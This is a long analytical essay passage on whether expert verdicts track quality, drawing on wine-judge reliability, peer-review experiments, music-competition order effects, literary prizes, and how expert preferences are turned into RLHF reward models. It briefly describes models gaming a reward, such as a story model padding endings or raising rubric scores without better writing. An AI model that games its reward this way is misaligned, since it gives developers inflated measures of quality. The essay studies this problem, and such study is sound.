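Suppose 300 people who know little about painting are divided into three equal groups. One group studies Chinese ink landscapes with teachers who praise restraint and empty space. Another studies Dutch still lifes with teachers who praise close detail and rich surfaces. The third spends the same number of hours learning a language. Afterwards, everyone gets the same short introduction, without opinions on quality, to Persian miniatures. They then choose between the paintings in 40 unsigned pairs.

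If training only teaches people to like a style, the first group should tend to choose the sparer miniatures and the second group the more detailed ones. If it makes them better at recognizing quality, the two groups should often agree, even when the tastes they were taught would lead them to disagree. They should also agree with each other more than either agrees with the language students, whose choices show what people prefer without art training.

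Suppose the majorities in the two art groups choose the same miniature in 34 of the 40 pairs, while the language students' majority agrees with them in only 21 of those 34. This would suggest that two very different kinds of training had led people to similar judgments. If the art groups agreed in only 20 pairs, and most of their disagreements matched differences between their teachers' tastes, learned taste would be a better explanation.

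The experimenters should test discrimination separately, for instance by asking everyone to spot small changes in copies of the miniatures. If the art students did much better on this test but made the same choices as the language students between the original paintings, we could conclude that training had improved their ability to see differences without noticeably changing their evaluations.

Some students would probably drop out because they disliked what they were studying, as in Hannah's course in atonal music. The researchers should therefore collect judgments of the miniatures from everyone they originally assigned, including people who left after a week.

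Even then, the art groups might agree because both sets of teachers encouraged students to admire difficult work or distrust anything immediately pretty. The researchers could reduce this risk by repeating the experiment with other traditions and with teachers who disagree about difficulty and prettiness as well as detail.

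## Records of juries, competitions and reviewers

Wine judges, piano juries and scientific reviewers have left records of thousands of verdicts. We can use these records to check whether a judge gives the same wine the same score twice, whether two panels choose the same papers, and whether winners do better later.

Psychologists call the agreement between repeated judgments of the same thing *reliability*. *Validity* is how well the judgments measure what we want them to, which here is quality. A judge who ranked wines by how dark they looked would be very reliable, because he would give almost the same ranking every day, but his ranking would be valid only if darker wines were better. A very good judge still has to be reliable, because someone who gives a wine gold in the morning and bronze in the afternoon can't be right both times.

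### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested the 65 to 70 judges at the California State Fair each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts received 30 wines, including some poured three times from the same bottle.

About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

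Some judges will be consistent by luck, especially if we count neighbouring medals as the same verdict. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a test that accounts for this by calculating how often a judge would pass by chance. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had extensive professional experience.

Tasting 30 wines in a row is hard, and the same judges might do better with three wines at dinner. But competitions award their medals under these conditions, so the results are a fair test of the medals, though they may understate the judges' ability.

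### What an unreliable judge can still do

Suppose a judge scores wines out of 100, and her scores vary randomly around what each wine deserves, with a standard deviation of four points. If one wine deserves two points more than another, she will score it higher only about 64 per cent of the time. If it deserves 15 points more, she will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Her scores are therefore very useful for identifying bad wines, but they give little help in choosing between two similarly good ones.

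Averaging helps with the close comparison. Four such judges with independent errors would put the better of the two similar wines first about 76 per cent of the time. (Judges who share errors would improve on her less, because they count as fewer than four.)

Whether experts can detect differences in quality therefore depends on how large those differences are. Hodgson's judges could have agreed about which wines were faulty even if they failed to give the same wine the same medal twice.

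### Thirteen competitions

Winemakers often enter the same wine in several competitions. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) compared the results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those gold-medal wines won nothing in at least one other competition.

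The 84 per cent figure is less damning than it seems. If a good wine has a 70 per cent chance of winning a medal at any competition, then after winning gold at one and entering four others, it has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of winning no medal in at least one of those four.

Hodgson also found that a wine's chance of winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of whether it won gold at another. This result is much worse for the judges, because a lottery would produce the same pattern. If five competitions each gave gold to a random 12 per cent of their entries, about 47 per cent of the wines that entered all five would win at least one.

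This is strong evidence against relying on a single gold medal. It doesn't show that the judges would give gold to a bad wine, because awarding gold means telling very good wines from good ones, and unreliable judges get such close comparisons wrong.

The way competitions combine scores may add to the problem. They usually add up the judges' ratings. *Wine stars and bars* acknowledges that ratings are not merely random, but lists several reasons to distrust the totals. One is that a judge who uses a wide range of scores has more influence than one who uses a narrow range. If Greta scores wines from 60 to 100 and Frank scores them from 85 to 90, the totals will mostly follow Greta's scores.

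### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether two groups of experts would choose the same research papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the second experiment, the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

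| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent. Two committees that each accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1 per cent of submissions (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if new reviewers had repeated the process.

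The figure of 23.0 per cent also slightly understates how often the committees disagreed. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees split on 203 of 764, or 26.6 per cent.

Many of the splits were over borderline papers. Disagreement fell to 16.0 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated a weak acceptance as consistent with a rejection, and a near miss as consistent with an acceptance. They also showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of the replies, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45 per cent the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7 per cent the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions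 even though each was unanimous.

The committees did worst at picking out the very best work. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have put about one paper on both lists, so the committees had some ability here, but not much. By contrast, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other.

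The correlation of 0.59 between the committees' scores limits how valid those scores could be. If their errors are independent, neither committee's scores can correlate with quality above the square root of 0.59, about 0.77, and the correlation could be far lower. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so agree perfectly but choose badly.

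Cortes and Lawrence also model why reviewers disagree. They divide each score into three parts: the opinion all reviewers of the paper share, how generous the reviewer is in general, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores comes from individual opinion.

They think this fits the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but their calculation treats each committee as a single reviewer. Each committee had at least three reviewers, and averaging their scores should have cancelled some of the personal opinion. With three reviewers per committee, the correlation under the model's assumptions should have been about 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The lower observed correlation suggests that reviewers on the same committee shared some of their errors, perhaps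 because they discussed the papers.

Newer data give similar results. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analysed 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. No paper there had two committees, so Huang used the spread of each paper's scores to simulate a second committee's decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. These figures are probably too low, since Huang's method gave 21.9 per cent disagreement with four reviewers per paper, compared with 26.6 per cent in the 2021 experiment.

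Huang attributes between 38 and 58 per cent of the variation in scores to the quality of the papers. But "quality" in this model means whatever a paper's reviewers agree about, so it includes any taste they share and any agreement they reached through discussion.

Comparisons between different fields are less reliable still. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 ICLR papers on 219 topics and found that papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on the topic, by a ratio of eight to one in the most extreme comparison they report. They point out that this doesn't prove unfairness, because papers with equal scores may differ in quality. But a six on one topic may not mean the same as a six on another, much as Hales doubted that we can compare a porter with a Platonic dialogue.

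The difference between coarse and fine judgments also appears in peer review. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained AI models to predict acceptance from anonymous papers. Their best model correctly predicted the decision on 68 per cent of ICLR papers. It did best on the papers that reviewers had rated highest and lowest, while those in the middle remained unpredictable. So something in the papers separates the extremes, although a model could learn a shared fashion as easily as a shared standard of quality.

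### The pianist who plays first

A jury whose members agree may still be wrong, so we also want to know whether its favourites later succeed. But winning may itself cause that success.

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium is one of the most demanding in classical music. Twelve pianists reach the final, and two play each evening for six evenings. Each has had a week to learn a new concerto that nobody on the jury knows either. The organizers draw the order of play by lot before the competition begins.

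Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions*, analysed the piano and violin finals from 1956 to 1999 and found strong evidence of bias in the rankings. Musicians who played later in the week did better on average, and so did the second of the two who played each evening. The order was drawn at random, so playing later can't be a sign of greater ability. The jurors may have become less severe as they got used to the concerto.

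In *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) used this unfairness to test whether a high rank itself helps a pianist's career. Pianists who rank highly go on to have better careers, but normally we can't tell whether the rank helped them or they were simply better pianists. Because the draw is random, those who play on the first evening should be as talented on average as the others. If their careers are also worse, their lower rank is the likely reason.

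*Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) uses data on the 132 pianists who were finalists in eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. It measures their later success by how many of three catalogues of recordings list them and by their total rating from twelve critics, out of a maximum of 48. In a simple comparison, each place higher in the ranking was associated with 0.092 more catalogues and 1.475 more points from the critics.

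Ginsburgh then used only the part of each pianist's rank that could be predicted from playing first on the opening night, playing first on any night, and gender. The estimated effect of each place rose to 0.188 catalogues (standard error 0.075) and 2.350 points (standard error 0.671). Finishing five places higher would therefore mean about one more catalogue and 12 more points. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect is really larger, but they are good evidence that rank itself helped careers.

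Including gender is a weakness because, if record companies treated women differently from men, gender would affect careers directly as well as through the ranking. The order of play is much safer, although a critic who heard a pianist struggle with an unfamiliar concerto on the opening night might have remembered it years later.

A prize can thus create the success that seems to confirm it. A jury might toss a coin to pick a winner from each of 100 pairs of equally good pianists. If the winners then got concerts and recordings, 80 of them might go on to have better careers than their rivals. The records would show that the jury had picked the more successful pianist 80 per cent of the time, even though its choices involved no insight into talent.

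Ginsburgh concludes that the finalists were probably not ranked according to talent. This goes too far, because the order of play explains part of the ranking and the rest may follow talent quite closely. He can't check this without a separate measure of talent, which he doesn't have.

### Experts against the public

If the order of performance sways experts, it may sway ordinary listeners more. Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, tested this with the Eurovision Song Contest, in which European countries compete with one song each. Until 1998 national juries voted, and the order of the songs was random.

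Haan and colleagues analysed 758 songs in 41 finals from 1957 to 1997. They scaled both order of appearance and final rank from 0 to 1, where a lower rank is better. The coefficient for order was −0.086. In a contest with 21 songs, moving from the first slot to the last would therefore improve a song's result by about 1.7 places.

The study compared experts with the public using the contests in which countries choose their own song. Expert juries had decided 44 of these contests, with 492 songs, and telephone votes had decided 26, with 256 songs. The order of appearance had a stronger effect when the public voted. This was also true in contests where the public had certainly been able to hear the songs beforehand, so the experts' advantage wasn't just that they had heard the songs more often.

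We can compare judges this way without deciding which songs are good. A judge whose verdict changes with the running order is responding to something other than the song. But a jury could ignore the running order and still fail to track quality, for example by always choosing the song with the most key changes.

Experts may also be swayed by influences that the public resists. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law compared juries' first prizes with audience prizes at 370 classical music competitions from 1979 to 2021. The two matched almost 40 per cent of the time, and agreement ranged from 27 per cent for piano to 75 per cent for conducting. With six finalists, chance alone would produce a match 17 per cent of the time. WU Vienna's *Crowd wisdom* (2024), an announcement of research on classical competitions, reports that audiences were less biased than juries about musicians' gender and origin and better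 at predicting who would succeed later.

It is awkward for juries that audiences predict musicians' careers better, since a first prize from the jury probably helps a career more than a prize from the audience. One possible explanation is that careers depend on pleasing audiences, so a jury might correctly identify the finest musician and still fail to predict who will sell tickets. But anyone who defends a jury by pointing to its winners' careers can't dismiss careers as a measure when audiences predict them better.

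### Films and novels

Ginsburgh also compared prizes with later reputation, once fashions had had more time to fade. For films, he used three lists of the hundred best, published in the late 1990s, and noted which films from 1950 to 1980 appeared on them. Of the 31 Best Picture Oscar winners from that period, 20 were on at least one list, but only about a quarter were on all three.

In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy gave the prize to a film other than the one later lists favoured. In 1952, for example, it chose *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the three lists, and didn't nominate *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three, for the prize.

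Ginsburgh takes this as a reason to doubt that prizes identify films that last, but Oscar winners were far more likely to make a list than films in general. Only 77 films from those years made any list, which is less than 2 per cent of releases even if only 4,000 films came out. Of the Oscar winners, 65 per cent did. Although the Academy was poor at choosing the best film of the year, it was apparently very good at choosing one from the top few per cent.

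The Oscar itself may have caused part of that success. Cinemas and television stations had probably shown the winners more often, and critics can only list films they have seen. Ginsburgh, however, sees no particular reason why decisions from decades earlier should sway critics in the 1990s. One of the lists also came from 1,500 leaders of the American film community, who may have shared the tastes of the Academy's voters.

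The results for novels are similar, with less sign of a prize effect. Ginsburgh looked at 70 books that won or were shortlisted for the Booker Prize between 1969 and 1982. In the first ten years, winners didn't go through significantly more editions than the other shortlisted books. He then counted editions from years 11 to 20, when he assumes readers had forgotten the prize. Only three of the 14 winners did better than their shortlisted rivals, nine did worse, and two tied.

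If a winner had to beat every rival to count as doing better, three in 14 is about what we would expect from choosing winners at random, since the shortlists averaged between five and six books a year, including the winners. The judges' choices seem not to have predicted which shortlisted book would last longest. But we can't tell from this whether the shortlist was any good. Ginsburgh notes that he might have found a difference had he compared the winners with other books.

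He suggests that juries could name five nominees without ranking them, and Ginsburgh and Weyers later revisited whether we need rankings at all. Since 1993, the Queen Elisabeth competition has ranked only the first six of its twelve finalists.

### Reviewers and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence tracked how often other researchers cited the 2014 NeurIPS papers over seven years. Citations measure influence rather than quality, and a flawed paper may attract many, but the reviewers didn't decide how many each paper received.

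Reviewers' scores for the 414 accepted papers showed no clear relationship with citations on a logarithmic scale (correlation 0.051, standard error 0.049). The correlation was 0.22 (standard error 0.038) for the 680 rejected papers, out of 1,264, that Cortes and Lawrence traced. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

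The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and scores predict less when they vary less. Suppose scores and citations had a correlation of 0.25 across all submissions. If both followed a normal distribution and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, we would expect a correlation of about 0.13 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones. The observed 0.051 is only about one and a half standard errors below 0.13. Reviewers who judged good and bad papers equally poorly might have produced roughly these results.

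Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

*ReviewGuard (2026)* also finds that human ratings only weakly predicted later citations among the 1,000 most cited of 5,567 accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.18. Its own AI system reached 0.427. The higher correlation might mean the papers contained clues that reviewers missed, but a language model may also have learned during training which papers became famous.

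Authors may know more about their papers than reviewers do. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers (2025)* used researchers' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another machine learning conference. Papers that authors ranked highly received more citations than papers they ranked low, even when the reviewers' scores were similar. Of the 22 submissions with more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 highly, while reviewers had scored 14 highly. That difference is small, and authors may also spend more time promoting their favorite papers, which would bring in citations whether or not those papers were better.

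## How expert preferences become a training signal for AI

An AI company can use an expert's verdict to change how its system answers everyone, whereas a wine competition uses a judge's verdict once, to award a medal. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between a system's answers, and training makes the system produce more answers like the ones they chose.

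### From a choice to a score

Suppose a company wants its language model, a system that generates text, to write better poems. It has the model write two poems in response to the same request for one about the sea. Edith reads both and picks one. She may also say how strongly she prefers it. But according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers have collected such ratings on an eight-point scale and kept only which answer the rater preferred.

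The company then trains a reward model to predict choices like Edith's. This is usually another language model, adapted to give each text a single score, r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each poem has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change it. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a poem is good, since Edith may have chosen the less bad of two bad poems.

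Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each choice carries a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the poem Edith chose scored one point higher than the one she rejected, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. When 73 raters in 100 choose a, the total penalty is lowest if a scores about one point higher than the alternative.

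Most pairs don't have 100 raters, so the reward model has to learn from what the winners of many different pairs have in common. *RLMR* (2025) describes a reward model for writing that learned from 200,000 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them.

Finally, the company trains the original model to raise r. The model writes several poems for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes poems like the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before. Edith takes no part in this stage. She may have compared a few hundred pairs, but the reward model scores many thousands of poems she will never read.

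### Lawyers and screenwriters

Companies now pay professionals well for this work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Mercor, which finds experts for AI developers, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and offered poets up to $150 an hour.

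Robin Palmer, a screenwriter recruited by Mercor, told CBS News in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that she spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write, and looks for weak structure, poor characterization and clunky transitions. She compared it to working with a student and telling them they are getting better. Her role is similar to that of the tutor who taught Daniel and Edith.

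Such workers usually have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so research papers show more clearly what happens to their verdicts. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues used more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters gave no reasons for their verdicts, so the researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write explanations. They kept about 1,400 for which Gemini had picked the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first. The explanations may be good, but they are guesses about why the screenwriters chose as they did.

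Li and colleagues then trained a reward model on these explanations, the remaining human verdicts and further pairs on which several AI models agreed. It matched human judgments 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They used the reward model to train another model to write stories.

In law, experts often write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. *LexRubric* (2026), which is designed to test models rather than train them, contains 12,337 expert-written criteria for 649 Chinese legal tasks, or about 19 per task. *LexReward* (2026) uses rubrics for training. It scores legal answers on style, use of facts and statutes, and reasoning, then turns the scores into pairs of better and worse answers.

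*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined rubrics with comparisons. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote the rubrics, an AI model or a fixed rule scored the answers, and people checked which answer in each pair was better. The researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs on which human and automatic verdicts matched. When people judged a small sample again without seeing the earlier verdicts, agreement was about 80 per cent.

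### A rating panel by Mill's standards

Mill required his judges to know both of the pleasures they compared. Raters know both texts in the sense that they have just read them and don't have to rely on memory, but they choose before seeing how either text works in use. A lawyer may prefer the clearer of two draft leases and never learn that it left out something important, because the dispute that would reveal the omission is three years away.

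It is harder to know whether raters are equally capable of enjoying both texts. An interview can show that a screenwriter understands how films work, but she may still find thrillers exciting and quiet family stories dull. This condition hardly applies in law, since few people read indictments for pleasure. The company wants to know which answer is more accurate or useful, which is a different question from Mill's.

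Mill also told judges to set aside moral obligation and consequences. A company may want raters to consider them, for instance by preferring an answer that is less likely to cause harm. It gives raters detailed instructions about what to prioritize, and Lambert asks whether professional raters follow those instructions or their own values. If a rater prefers one story but chooses the other because the instructions favour it, her label doesn't show which story she enjoyed more.

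Raters often choose on behalf of other users. A lawyer who compares two answers to a tenant's question has to consider which would help the tenant. She may be excellent at judging whether the answers are legally correct but poor at judging which one a worried tenant would understand.

Mill's condition about habits of self-observation matters more when people judge for hours at a time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels and, through them, the trained model. A tired rater, for example, might begin to favour short answers without noticing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in one dataset varied by degrees, with no clear division between good and bad raters, so a company can't solve this problem simply by removing a few careless people.

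Finally, Mill let the majority decide. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the size of the majority into a gap between scores, so a 60–40 split gives a gap of about 0.4 points. But the gap is the same whether 100 raters all lean slightly towards a and each choose it 60% of the time, or 60 strongly prefer it and 40 strongly prefer the alternative. Mill asked for a decided preference, and a reward model trained only on which option won can't distinguish between the two panels.

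### Quality plus taste

Even raters who met all of Mill's conditions might share a learned taste, as Daniel and Edith do. To see what this does to a reward model, let a rater's score for a text be

r = q + t

where q is the text's quality and t is the number of points that her school's taste adds or takes away. (Someone who held the constitutive reading and counted only Edith's school as competent would say there is no separate t, because whatever the school prefers is better.)

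Suppose a ballad, a, is better than a sonnet, b, by 0.5 points, but Edith's school deducts 1.0 points from the ballad. The ballad's score minus the sonnet's is then 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the school chooses the better poem only about 38 per cent of the time.

The company's estimate of that percentage has a standard error of about five points with 100 independent choices and about half a point with 10,000. More choices give a more precise estimate of how often the school prefers the sonnet, but they don't show why. The company would get the same 38 per cent if the ballad were worse by 0.5 points and the school had no taste for either form, because the labels determine only the sum q + t.

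Clara studied elsewhere. Suppose her school's taste adds 0.2 points in the ballad's favour, which makes the gap 0.7. People trained there would then choose the ballad about 67 per cent of the time. The company now knows that the two schools' tastes differ by 1.2 points, but it still doesn't know which school is closer to the truth.

Averaging the two gaps gives the ballad a lead of 0.1. The ballad is correctly ahead, but by much less than the true 0.5, because the schools' tastes average −0.4 instead of zero. If Clara's school had been neutral, the average gap would have been zero, and the company would have concluded that the poems were equally good. Adding an unbiased school can therefore give a worse answer than adding one with the opposite bias.

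Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove a more general version of this problem. They study Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to decide which volunteer-written fact-checks to display. In their model, a reviewer's rating is the note's quality plus the product of the reviewer's ideology and the note's political leaning. Both are positive on the right, so a right-wing reviewer rates a right-leaning note above its quality.

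In their example, note A has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1, while note B has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of 1. A reviewer with an ideology of 2 rates A at 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and B at 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. If we had put the neutral point one step further to the right, the same reviewer would have an ideology of 1, and A and B would have qualities of −0.2 and 1.6. The ratings would still be −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 and 1.6 + 1 = 2.6. Every other reviewer's ratings would also stay the same, so the ratings fit equally well whether A or B is the better note.

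No method can recover the correct ranking from the ratings alone, because it also needs an assumption about who is neutral. The core of Community Notes' method implicitly makes such an assumption. Gamba and colleagues show that, if quality is unrelated to political leaning, this core method reliably ranks notes correctly only when the reviewers are neutral on average.

Researchers can avoid the problem in a simulation because they set the true scores themselves. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a labeller whose score is the true score plus an adjustable bias, so researchers can count how many labels the bias has made wrong. A company that hires Edith can't make this count because it has no true scores for poems.

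### Selecting for the score

Edith's occasional slips should largely cancel out over many labels, but her school's taste will remain in the reward model. Training the poetry model to raise r then selects for that taste as well as for quality.

Suppose q and t are independent across the poems the model writes, and both are normally distributed and equally variable. If one poem scores three points above average, we should expect 1.5 of those points to come from quality and 1.5 from taste. In general, quality's expected share of a gain in score is

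Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(t))

This is a half when the variances are equal, and a quarter when taste has three times the variance of quality.

Suppose a company generates 100 poems, whose quality has a standard deviation of one point, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the company could select directly for quality, the best poem would be about 2.5 points better than average.

| Variance of taste | Expected gain in score | Expected gain in quality |
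|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The score rises most with the third reward model, even though quality rises least, so a company that tracked only the score would think that model was working best. In all three cases, the selected poem should still be better than average.

Selection can also fail to improve quality at all if the school's taste works against it. When q and t are correlated, quality's share of the gain becomes

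(Var(q) + Cov(q, t)) / (Var(q) + Var(t) + 2Cov(q, t))

where Cov(q, t), the covariance, is negative if better poems tend to please the school's taste less. With variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of −1, the share is zero. The correlation in that case is about −0.58. If it were more strongly negative, we should expect the poems to get worse as their scores rose.

These calculations describe a choice among poems the model already writes. Training can go further because it changes what the model writes, and some features that raters like are much easier to add than quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties for faults in creative writing. One penalizes dialogue that sounds dramatic and seems deep but contradicts itself or goes in circles. Another penalizes stories of more than 2,500 words that continue past their natural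 end with repeated epilogues. A screenwriter could like dramatic dialogue and a good epilogue without wanting either fault.

Some of the distortion may come from the reward model rather than the raters. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models tended to favour more fluent stories and were poor at predicting which stories people preferred. Even the best model it tested, GPT-4o, got only 66.3 per cent right. A company might therefore train its model towards fluent prose even if its screenwriters didn't particularly like it.

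### Separating quality from taste

It helps to have some answers that people can check. A lawyer can look up whether a statute exists, whatever her school taught her about style. Huang and colleagues found that AI judges chose the better legal answer more often when they could see a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 86.9 to 91.8 per cent, and GPT-5.2 from 80.5 to 88.7. We would expect some improvement, because the annotators had used the reference answers to write the rubrics that determined the correct verdicts. The references helped less reliably with legal writing, where three of the five models improved and two got worse.

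A company could measure a taste using questions whose answers can be checked. Suppose lawyers from one school choose between equally correct answers, and pick the one with more Latin 73 per cent of the time. Their taste for Latin is worth about one point, which the company could subtract from the answer with more Latin when comparing answers nobody can check. This assumes that the Latin adds nothing to an answer's quality, and that the lawyers like it as much in a long pleading as in a short reply. The method would be of little use for fiction, where we can check that the plot is consistent but not whether a scene is moving.

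Hiring raters from several schools helps if the schools' tastes differ. Suppose taste has three times the variance of quality, and the company averages the scores of four schools whose tastes are independent and equally variable. The variance of the averaged taste falls from 3 to 0.75, so quality's share of the expected gain rises from a quarter to about 57 per cent. Hiring four times as many raters from one school would leave that share at a quarter, because those raters share a taste. If all four schools like Latin, averaging won't remove that preference.

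The company could instead reward only what every school likes. In the model that Gamba and colleagues use, a note that reviewers on both sides rate highly must have high quality and little political leaning, so the choice of neutral point hardly matters. But this rule would not reward an excellent ballad that one school hated.

Stated criteria let outsiders see what a school rewards. If Edith's rubric gives a poem a point for having fourteen lines, Clara can object to that criterion, which she couldn't do if Edith had only named the poem she preferred. *LexReward* scores style separately from legal reasoning, which also lets a developer see which of the two has improved. But someone still has to decide which criteria measure quality, and experts may write their own taste into the criteria.

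This is especially likely if the rubric comes from the expert's verdicts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to turn an expert evaluator's scores into a rubric for a weaker model to follow. If the expert were Edith, a faithful rubric would reproduce her preference for sonnets along with her skill at judging metre.

Training can also raise a model's scores on a fixed rubric without reliably improving its writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues trained a model to write short fiction, with an AI judge scoring each story against a fixed list of criteria. The scores rose steadily to near the maximum. But when another AI model compared the stories with those from the untrained model, it found no consistent improvement as training went on.

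Motwani and colleagues got better results by comparing stories in pairs and introducing the criteria gradually. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the method produced stories those people liked more. But their choices, like Edith's, reflect both quality and taste, so we can't tell from this how much of the improvement was in quality.

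## What studies of expert and lay raters of AI output have found

Whether training seems to have improved a model's writing may depend on who reads it. In a widely reported early study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that untrained readers couldn't reliably tell AI poems from poems by famous poets and tended to rate the AI poems higher, perhaps because they were easier to understand. The model they used is long out of date, and because they asked only untrained readers, they couldn't show whether people who read a lot of poetry would have chosen differently.

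### Writers against language models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave the same texts to trained and untrained readers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, and asked them to imitate 50 admired authors, such as Alice Munro and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each author, each writer received twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and an outline of a real passage to write up in 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages.

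Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on everything the author had published except the passage it would later have to write.

The 28 writers then joined 131 college-educated lay judges as expert judges, but never judged their own work. Nobody told the judges which passages came from AI. Three experts and five lay judges compared each human passage with an AI one, and the majority in each group decided which was better written.

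| Pairs in which the majority preferred the human passage | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Against prompted models (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Against fine-tuned models (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but chose the fine-tuned models' writing in 62.2 per cent of pairs. According to the paper's summary, lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. However, their preference was clear only after fine-tuning, because the result for the prompted models, 44 per cent of 150 pairs, is too close to half to rule out chance.

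The prompted and fine-tuned conditions differed in the models used and the authors imitated. The choice of model doesn't explain the reversal, because experts preferred GPT-4o in only 12 per cent of its comparisons when it was prompted and in about five times that share after fine-tuning. The difference in authors might explain a little of it, because the fine-tuned models imitated only 30 of the 50.

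The evidence is weaker that experts came to prefer the AI text, rather than just losing their preference for the human one. The 90 pairs cover only 30 authors, so they are not 90 independent tests. If all three pairs for an author always went the same way, 62.2 per cent would be only about 1.3 standard errors above half.

The human writers were also paid $75 to imitate somebody else in a short passage, so the result doesn't show that a fine-tuned model writes better fiction than they do. The prompted models date from 2024, so experts might respond differently to newer ones.

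### Agreement and reasons

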